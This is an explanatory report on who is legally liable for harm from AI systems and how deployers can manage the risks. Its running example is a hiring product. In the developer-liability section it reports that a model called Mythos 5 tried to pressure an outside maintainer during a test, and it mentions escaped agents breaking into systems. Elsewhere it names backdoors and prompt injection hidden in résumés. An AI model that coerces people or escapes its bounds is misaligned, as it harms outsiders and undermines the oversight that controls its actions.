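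Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, sees the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. It is weak authority because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. California has since addressed the airline's argument in a statute, AB 316. According to Srinivasan (2026), the statute has been in force since January 2026 and prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

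In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that built a hiring system rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his main discrimination claims to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to Workday's software the traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

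These preliminary rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, but they show why an applicant might prefer to sue the builder. Each employer sees only its own rejections, while Workday knows how its product works and may be able to compare results across many employers. Saying it did not know about any discrimination would be of limited help to Workday, because part of the claim is for *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended this. If the theory succeeds, a software firm could be liable to applicants it has never dealt with.

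In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Google built both the model and the product, so it could see more of the chain than Air Canada or most software firms could. It could not read every summary before publication, but this did not excuse it. The ruling gives little guidance on how a court would divide responsibility between separate companies. Its reasoning would still count against a newspaper or review site that published summaries from someone else's model, because the summaries would also express the publisher's business activities. Schneier discussed what would follow "if the German ruling holds",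 so the ruling may not be final.

Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 false summaries per second, based on more than five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. This assumes that every search produces a summary, which is not true. But even a small fraction of that number would be far too many for people to check, so Google would have to improve the system, show fewer summaries or pay for some of the harm.

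The defendants were a deployer, a system builder and a company that filled every role. None of the cases tested whether a developer that supplied only the model would be liable.

### Duties to achieve a result

Some regulation requires a result, not just reasonable care, so ignorance is even less of an excuse. Reed and colleagues give data protection and UK financial services as examples.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version the UK kept after leaving the EU, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the *controller*. It must comply with the data protection principles, including accuracy, and be able to show that it does. In the hiring example, the employer is a controller. If the model invented a criminal conviction for an applicant, the employer could not excuse the false record by saying it had no access to the model. Reed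 and colleagues reason that deciding to use an AI is itself a decision about how to process the data, so the AI's actions cannot be separated from that decision.

Regulators elsewhere in Europe have taken the same view of the GDPR. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence.

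The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) likewise sets outcomes that banks and other financial firms must achieve, and some senior managers are personally responsible for them. If a bank's AI adviser recommends an unsuitable product, the bank would therefore struggle to shift the blame to its supplier. The FCA's earlier papers suggested it would be unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence, but its 2026 Mills Review leaves the question to future reform of liability rules.

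The best argument for such duties is that the customer has even less information than the firm. A bank can test the tool, demand documents from the supplier, limit what the tool may do or decline to buy it. Its customer can do none of these things and may not know the tool exists. If the duty moved to the supplier whenever a bank could not inspect a tool, banks would have a reason to prefer such tools.

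In practice the duty is less absolute than it sounds. Reed and colleagues note that regulators often treat a firm leniently if it has followed official guidance, and may require it only to correct the failure. Controls can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so a severe penalty for an isolated error is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like "due diligence", stricter than reasonable care but short of a guarantee. The bank remains responsible for the bad advice, and its precautions mainly affect the penalty.

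The duty also does not give the bank any control over the model. UK financial regulation is beginning to address this by letting the authorities designate important suppliers as "critical third parties" and regulate them directly. Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to receive this status by the end of 2026. A designated supplier would have its own duties, mostly to manage its risks, and the bank would keep its duties to customers.

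### Whether model developers should owe more

On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argued that important gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for model developers. For example, the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure in the UK AI Security Institute's July test had no contract with Anthropic or the institute. The maintainer escaped serious damage, but if the malicious code had reached someone's computer, that person would have needed a legal claim against one of the two organisations.

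The EU's product rules might not provide a legal basis for a claim. They apply to products on the market or in use, which may exclude a model that a developer is still testing internally. Only individuals can claim under them, so a company would need another legal basis if an escaped agent broke into its systems. Jahangir reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, see the recent incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

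In the United States, victims would usually have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

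Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that act against their instructions. A policy that relies on lawsuits can only be as effective as the claims people can win. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

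Others think existing law can deal with much of the problem. An article in Lawfare argues that current liability rules can cover harm by agents, and that developers are generally best placed to prevent it through their choices of training data, design and safeguards. They can also spread the cost across their customers through their prices. This argument is persuasive for a hidden backdoor or a model's readiness to attack outsiders, but less so for the chatbot leak described earlier, which the builder could have prevented by limiting access to the database.

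The case against wider liability starts from the same difference. A developer that had to pay for every phishing fraud might refuse to let its model write ordinary marketing emails. Strict liability might also lead developers to stop publishing open models, which they cannot recall. Customers whose uses are harmless would also pay higher prices. Schneier, who favours holding companies to what their AI says, acknowledges that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. That would be the right result for some uses, since a product that is profitable only when other people bear the losses it causes may not be worth having. But it would be a loss when the use is valuable and the developer could not have prevented the harm.

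A narrower rule could meet many of these objections by requiring a developer to pay compensation when it knew about a fault, or would have found it with reasonable testing, and neither corrected it nor warned its customers. The rule would cover the developer that discovered that its model penalized career gaps and said nothing, but not one whose model wrote an innocent-looking email for a fraudster. The claimant would still have to find out what the developer had known and trace the harm to its model. Srinivasan wants legislators to require systems that make such tracing possible, and to do so before harms force courts to improvise.

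## Which risks an organisation can manage

The law may hold the employer in the hiring example responsible for faults it did not cause and can't repair, so the employer should work out which risks it can manage itself before it starts using the product. Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has the information and capability to do something useful, could develop that capability, or is much better placed than others in the chain. Under this rule, the employer should test the software for bias even if it has never done so before, because it could edit a few dozen résumés and compare the scores.

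### Two questions about each risk

An organisation can sort its risks by whether it can see them and whether it can change the outcome. It can see a risk if it knows from tests, documents or experience what goes wrong and roughly when. It can change the outcome if it has its own effective way to prevent or reduce the harm.

| | It can change the outcome | It can't change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
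| It can see the risk | Control the risk directly | Demand action from the supplier |
| It can't see the risk | Limit the damage without knowing the cause | Decline the use |

The employer can directly control how many applications its recruiter reads. It knows that the recruiter stops after 40, and it can ask for 150. A hospital can also control where it uses an alert. It can calculate from the vendor's error rates how many false alarms to expect on the general wards, and keep the alert in the specialist unit if there would be too many.

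Suppose instead that a recruiter opens the ranking and finds people who applied to a different company. The employer can see that the product is mixing up customers' data, but only the software firm can fix it. Hospitals that used Epic's original sepsis model could notice that some alerts arrived after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, but only Epic could make the model depend less on those orders. In both cases the customer should demand a correction by a fixed date and decide what to do until then. The employer should stop using the product immediately, because each day could expose more applicants' data. A hospital might reasonably keep the late alerts while it waits, provided nobody relies on them.

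An organisation can sometimes limit damage even if it never finds the cause. The employer may not learn why the model invents explanations of unfamiliar qualifications, or how often, but it can have a recruiter look up the certificate before anyone relies on the explanation. A bank can't predict which wording will trick its customer-service chatbot, but it can restrict the chatbot to the logged-in customer's account.

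Other uses offer neither kind of protection. An employer might want to automatically reject applicants whose personalities a product rated poorly on video. If the vendor has no evidence that the ratings predict job performance, the employer has no correct answers to test against, and nobody would review the rejections. Or a clinic without night staff might want a chatbot to tell patients whether they need emergency care. A patient wrongly told to wait could be seriously ill by morning and go to a hospital instead, so the clinic might never hear of the mistake. Both organisations should decline these uses. The clinic could still use the chatbot during the day, with a nurse approving each answer.

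An employer can change which responses are available to it by spending money or bargaining. For example, a test can reveal a fault that the employer could not see before, and a setting for hiding employment dates would give it control that only the software firm had.

Barrett and colleagues also list accepting a risk as a possible response, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. Acceptance makes sense when the likely harm is a clumsy phrase in a job advert, but it is harder to justify when someone outside the organisation bears the harm. For example, an employer that accepts a small chance of rejecting a good applicant still has many other candidates, but the applicant may miss out on a job she needed.

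### How firms check the AI they buy

Some of the best recent evidence on deployers comes from British finance. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the FCA, among firms the two regulate. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated most important, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%.

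Only 24% of the firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. For bought-in systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and on contracts. About half had difficulty overseeing systems that other companies supplied or strongly influenced, and 54% found it hard to apply their usual rules for checking models to a vendor's model.

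Relying on a vendor's assurance can be reasonable, since the vendor may have tested the product far more thoroughly than a customer could. But the assurance can't cover faults the vendor never looked for or uses it didn't know about. The figures don't show how many firms ran their own tests.

The two sponsors supervise the firms that answered, so those firms have a reason to overstate what they know. The percentages also count each firm equally, although ten firms had 43% of the systems and almost half reported ten systems or fewer. The typical answer may therefore be a poor guide to the banks that use AI most. A warehouse company buying its first screening tool probably knows even less about it than these firms know about their systems, because banks have long had specialists who check statistical models.

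In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervisory work. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

### Controls that need no view of the model

A deployer that knows little about a model can still control what the model's output leads to. IMDA, the Singapore agency that published the *Starter Kit* for testing, takes this approach in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026 and updated on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the first of the framework's four parts covers assessing and bounding the risks. The others cover human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of end users.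 Starting with the bounds suits a deployer that can't inspect the model, because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

The May update drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving companies including PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie says the case studies cover subjects including agents that work together, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias. The law firm Rajah & Tann, whose head of technology contributed to the update, says in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies and Best Practices* that they are meant to help organisations learn from how their peers applied the recommendations. The case studies give organisations useful examples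 to copy, but they are weaker evidence that the measures prevent harm, because showing that would require comparing these organisations with similar ones that did not use the measures.

Seven controls need no knowledge of how a model works. Each has a cost, and each can fail.

#### Narrow permissions

Reed and colleagues distinguish between an agent's goal, which the user sets, and the choice of how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. Permissions limit that choice. The employer could restrict the hiring product to reading the applications for one vacancy and writing a score. Recruiters would then have to send invitations and book interviews themselves.

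Permissions often widen over time, as one manager asks for calendar access and another for email. Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. An agent that can read applicants' files and open web pages could leak a phone number by including it in the address of a page it requests. The employer should review the whole set of permissions whenever it adds one. Limiting permissions does not prevent unfair scores.

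#### Reversible actions

The employer could hold each rejection for ten days before the product sends it. If a check in that time found a fault, the recruiter could restore the affected applicants to the list. But 260 people would wait longer for an answer, and some may turn down other jobs while they wait.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the action, and only if the employer can still undo that action. Once another candidate has signed a contract, restoring the warehouse supervisor to the list won't get her that job, and no one can recall personal data that an agent has already sent to a stranger. IMDA's framework treats irreversible actions as natural points to require a person's approval.

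#### Fixed versions

If the software firm keeps the product on one version of the model, last month's test results still apply to this month's product. But the employer misses improvements in newer versions and must retest everything when the host retires the old one.

A fixed version keeps its faults, including security weaknesses that attackers have had time to study. "Fixed" may also refer only to the model, in which case the scores can still change if the software firm rewrites the model's instructions or the host adds a filter. The employer should therefore ask for a fixed version of the whole product, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

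#### Human review with time and authority

Reading all 300 applications at three minutes each takes 15 hours and costs €600 at €40 an hour. The employer could instead read a random 50 of the 260 that the recruiter would otherwise skip, which costs €100. If 5 of the 50 deserved an interview, the employer could estimate that about 26 of the 260 did. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 55, but even 10 would be a good reason to stop rejecting applications unread.

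The recruiter should judge each résumé before seeing its score, to reduce automation bias. Reading the product's reasons for the score is no substitute, because the reasons a language model gives for an answer need not be connected to how it reached that answer, as Reed and colleagues point out. A recruiter who finds the product's paragraph about the supervisor sensible still has not checked the score.

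Reviewers also need authority. If recruiters must explain every override to a manager but never an acceptance, accepting becomes safer for their careers. The employer can remove this pressure by asking them to explain a random sample of both.

#### Monitoring outcomes

The employer can compare scores with later outcomes, such as whether people with high scores did the job well, but this may take a year. The comparison also misses the most important mistake here, wrongly rejecting someone, because the employer never sees the work of people it rejected. A product that marks down every carer could look excellent, since everyone hired through it might be good.

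The employer can fill part of this gap by checking a random sample of low-ranked applicants, especially if it interviews some of them. To compare groups, it would also have to collect information about sex, ethnicity or caring duties, which applicants may not want to give and which the employer must protect. Some groups may also be too small to assess. An employer that receives three applications with Polish certificates a year will learn almost nothing about how the product ranks them.

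#### A fallback

A fallback is another way to do the work when the system is unavailable or suspected of being faulty. For the employer, this means having recruiters read applications by hand. If the product saves 13 hours per vacancy and the employer fills four vacancies a month, the employer needs 52 spare hours of recruiters' time to cover a month without the product. It also needs recruiters who still know how to assess a résumé without a score.

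Companies may be tempted to cut those hours once the product has worked well for a year. A second screening product is a cheaper fallback, but only if the component inventories show that the two products don't share a model or cloud host.

#### A way to switch off

Barrett and colleagues recommend having ways to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and making clear who is responsible for using them. In practice, one named person and a deputy should have the power to stop the product without asking permission. The employer should decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, such as a shift of more than five points in the average score of its 100 monthly test résumés, or any sign of another company's data. Some shutdowns will be false alarms, and each will delay filling a vacancy.

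Closing the recruiter's screen may not stop everything the product has started, because rejections may already be waiting in an email queue and an agent may have passed tasks to other services that continue without it. The off switch should also cancel the product's access to email, files and calendars, and someone should test the switch before an emergency.

### What suppliers and insurers can take over

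A contract or an insurance policy can cover the cost of harm but doesn't directly prevent it. In the earlier example of a liability cap, the employer had to bear €170,000 of the rejected applicants' claim. An insurer might cover most of that, or the employer must pay it all if the policy excludes claims involving AI, but in either case the supervisor still hasn't got the job.

Insurers can nevertheless encourage prevention by charging less to employers who check a sample of their rejections. Charging every employer the same may discourage prevention, because an insured employer has less to lose from a bad product.

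Insurers have begun to limit this cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a policy with a narrower version still insures against injury and property damage. These exclusions would matter most to a company whose chatbot defamed someone or gave dangerous advice. Employers usually insure against discrimination claims under a separate employment policy, so the employer in the example should read that policy and ask the insurer in writing whether it covers decisions made with an AI product.

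A fault in a widely used AI model can affect many organisations at once, which gives insurers good reason to be cautious and puts some risks beyond what any single deployer can manage. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 employers, each with a 1% chance of a €200,000 claim in a given year. It should expect ten claims, costing €2 million. If the employers' problems are unrelated, the chance of more than 20 claims is well below 1%, so the insurer can set a price with some confidence. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that leads to a claim from every employer. The average cost is still €2 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and owe €200 million in a bad one.

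### When many firms depend on the same models

An outage is the simplest way for many firms to fail together. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports that a failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 knocked several companies offline, including Lloyds Banking Group. A bank can prepare a fallback, but other banks may need the same spare capacity at the same time.

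Firms can also fail together while their systems keep running. For example, 100 investment firms might manage their holdings with AI agents that sell when prices fall sharply. Selling might be sensible for any one firm, but if all 100 sell at once, prices fall further and the agents sell more. Every firm could have tested its own agent and found nothing wrong. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has examined this danger. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could make markets more volatile and put pressure on firms' supplies of cash.

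The committee has become more worried this year. According to Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the evidence in April suggested that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, though the risk could grow quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that AI is connecting firms more closely through common technologies and providers, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents. In the survey that Wraight describes, 40% of firms rated their reliance on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

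Other shared harms are too small for any one deployer to notice. Suppose each of 1,000 employers receives 20 applications a year from people who have been carers, and a penalty for career gaps cuts the share who get an interview from 13% to 10%. Each employer would interview an average of two carers a year instead of 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the employers, carers would miss out on 600 interviews a year. Barrett and colleagues include such correlated discrimination among the factors that could make a general-purpose model's effects severe or even catastrophic.

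A deployer can help find these harms by reporting what it sees, and can avoid adding to them by keeping a way to be hired that doesn't depend on the score. But only someone with combined results from many employers could detect the missing 600 interviews. The software firm could do this for its own customers, and the model developer or a regulator could do it across several products.

### How far UK regulation has got

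In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were not doing enough about AI risks in finance. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Bank and the FCA ran no AI-specific stress tests of markets or cyber defences. The Treasury had also not designated any suppliers under the critical third parties regime, which lets regulators oversee important suppliers directly. The committee called for AI stress tests and asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

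The Treasury has begun designating critical third parties to the UK financial system. The first four, listed in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, are the British or European cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Their designations took effect on 13 July. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU had designated 19 technology suppliers under its equivalent law when Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* compared the two regimes.

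Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine suppliers Britain has designated. Regulators can oversee some model services through the cloud companies that host them, but the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that oversight covers only the resilience of services supplied to UK financial firms. Resilience mainly means that a service keeps working or recovers quickly. A hosted model that stayed online while misjudging loan applicants at 30 banks might therefore raise no concern under this regime. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, writes that an AI supplier could qualify if the failure or disruption of its services threatened financial stability, so the Treasury could still designate a model developer.

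Progress on stress tests is also partial. In April, Breeden rejected the committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that such tests are valuable. The Bank has since confirmed that its 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test covers sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, so it may not show what would happen if many firms' own agents made the same bad decision. The Bank is studying that danger separately, using simulations to see when trading agents move together and whether different objectives would prevent it.

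Regulators also need to know which firms share a supplier. Linklaters expects that from 2027 financial firms will have to report more detail about the outside companies they rely on, which should help. No comparable regime covers recruitment, where a model's failure would harm applicants but would not threaten the banking system.

### The hiring product, risk by risk

The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied all its controls. The table assumes that the employer tests the product before using it and takes every action listed.

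| Risk | Level | Who can see it | Who can change it | Employer's action | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged foreign certificates | Model | Employer or software firm, by testing | Developer, or software firm by adding facts | Have a recruiter read every application that lists one | The recruiter may misjudge them too |
| Lower scores for career gaps | Model and system | Anyone who compares edited résumés | Software firm, by withholding dates | Demand a correction, and read all applications with long gaps | Other signs of caring may still lower scores |
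| A hidden backdoor | Model | Perhaps nobody | Developer | Limit permissions and check the highest scorers | A trigger that looks ordinary may go unnoticed |
| Instructions hidden in a résumé | System | Software firm, or a recruiter who compares the file with the extracted text | Software firm | Limit permissions and check the highest scorers | Someone may gain a few places unfairly |
| An unannounced change of version | Model or system | Cloud host and software firm | Cloud host and software firm | Require notice, and rescore 100 test résumés monthly | Small changes may stay hidden |
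| Good applicants below the reading limit | Use | Employer, by sampling | Employer | Read the top half and a random sample of the rest | Some good applicants remain unread |
| Recruiters who follow the score | Use | Employer | Employer, and software firm by redesigning the screen | Have recruiters judge résumés before seeing scores | Tired recruiters may still skim |
| The same people rejected by many employers | All three | Software firm, developer or regulator | Software firm, developer or regulator | Report patterns, and offer a route that doesn't use the score | Other employers may still reject them |

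The employer should not deploy the product if a low score can end an application that no one reads or samples. In the warehouse supervisor's case, the employer should not have deployed it, because nobody checked any of the applications the recruiter left unread.

The employer should also not use the product while a known unfair penalty remains uncorrected, unless recruiters read every application the penalty could affect. The same applies if the software firm refuses to allow tests, or if the employer cannot override a score or switch the product off. Barrett and colleagues quote American guidance that when severe harm is occurring, deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. An employer that discovers one of these conditions after launch should return to reading applications by hand.

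The safeguards also reduce what the product is worth. Suppose the recruiter reads the top 150 applications, another 25 with long career gaps or foreign certificates, and a random 25 of the rest. Reading these 200 takes ten hours and costs €400, which is €200 less than reading all 300. The employer had expected to save €520 a vacancy. If the product costs more than €200 a vacancy, it would be cheaper to have someone read every application.
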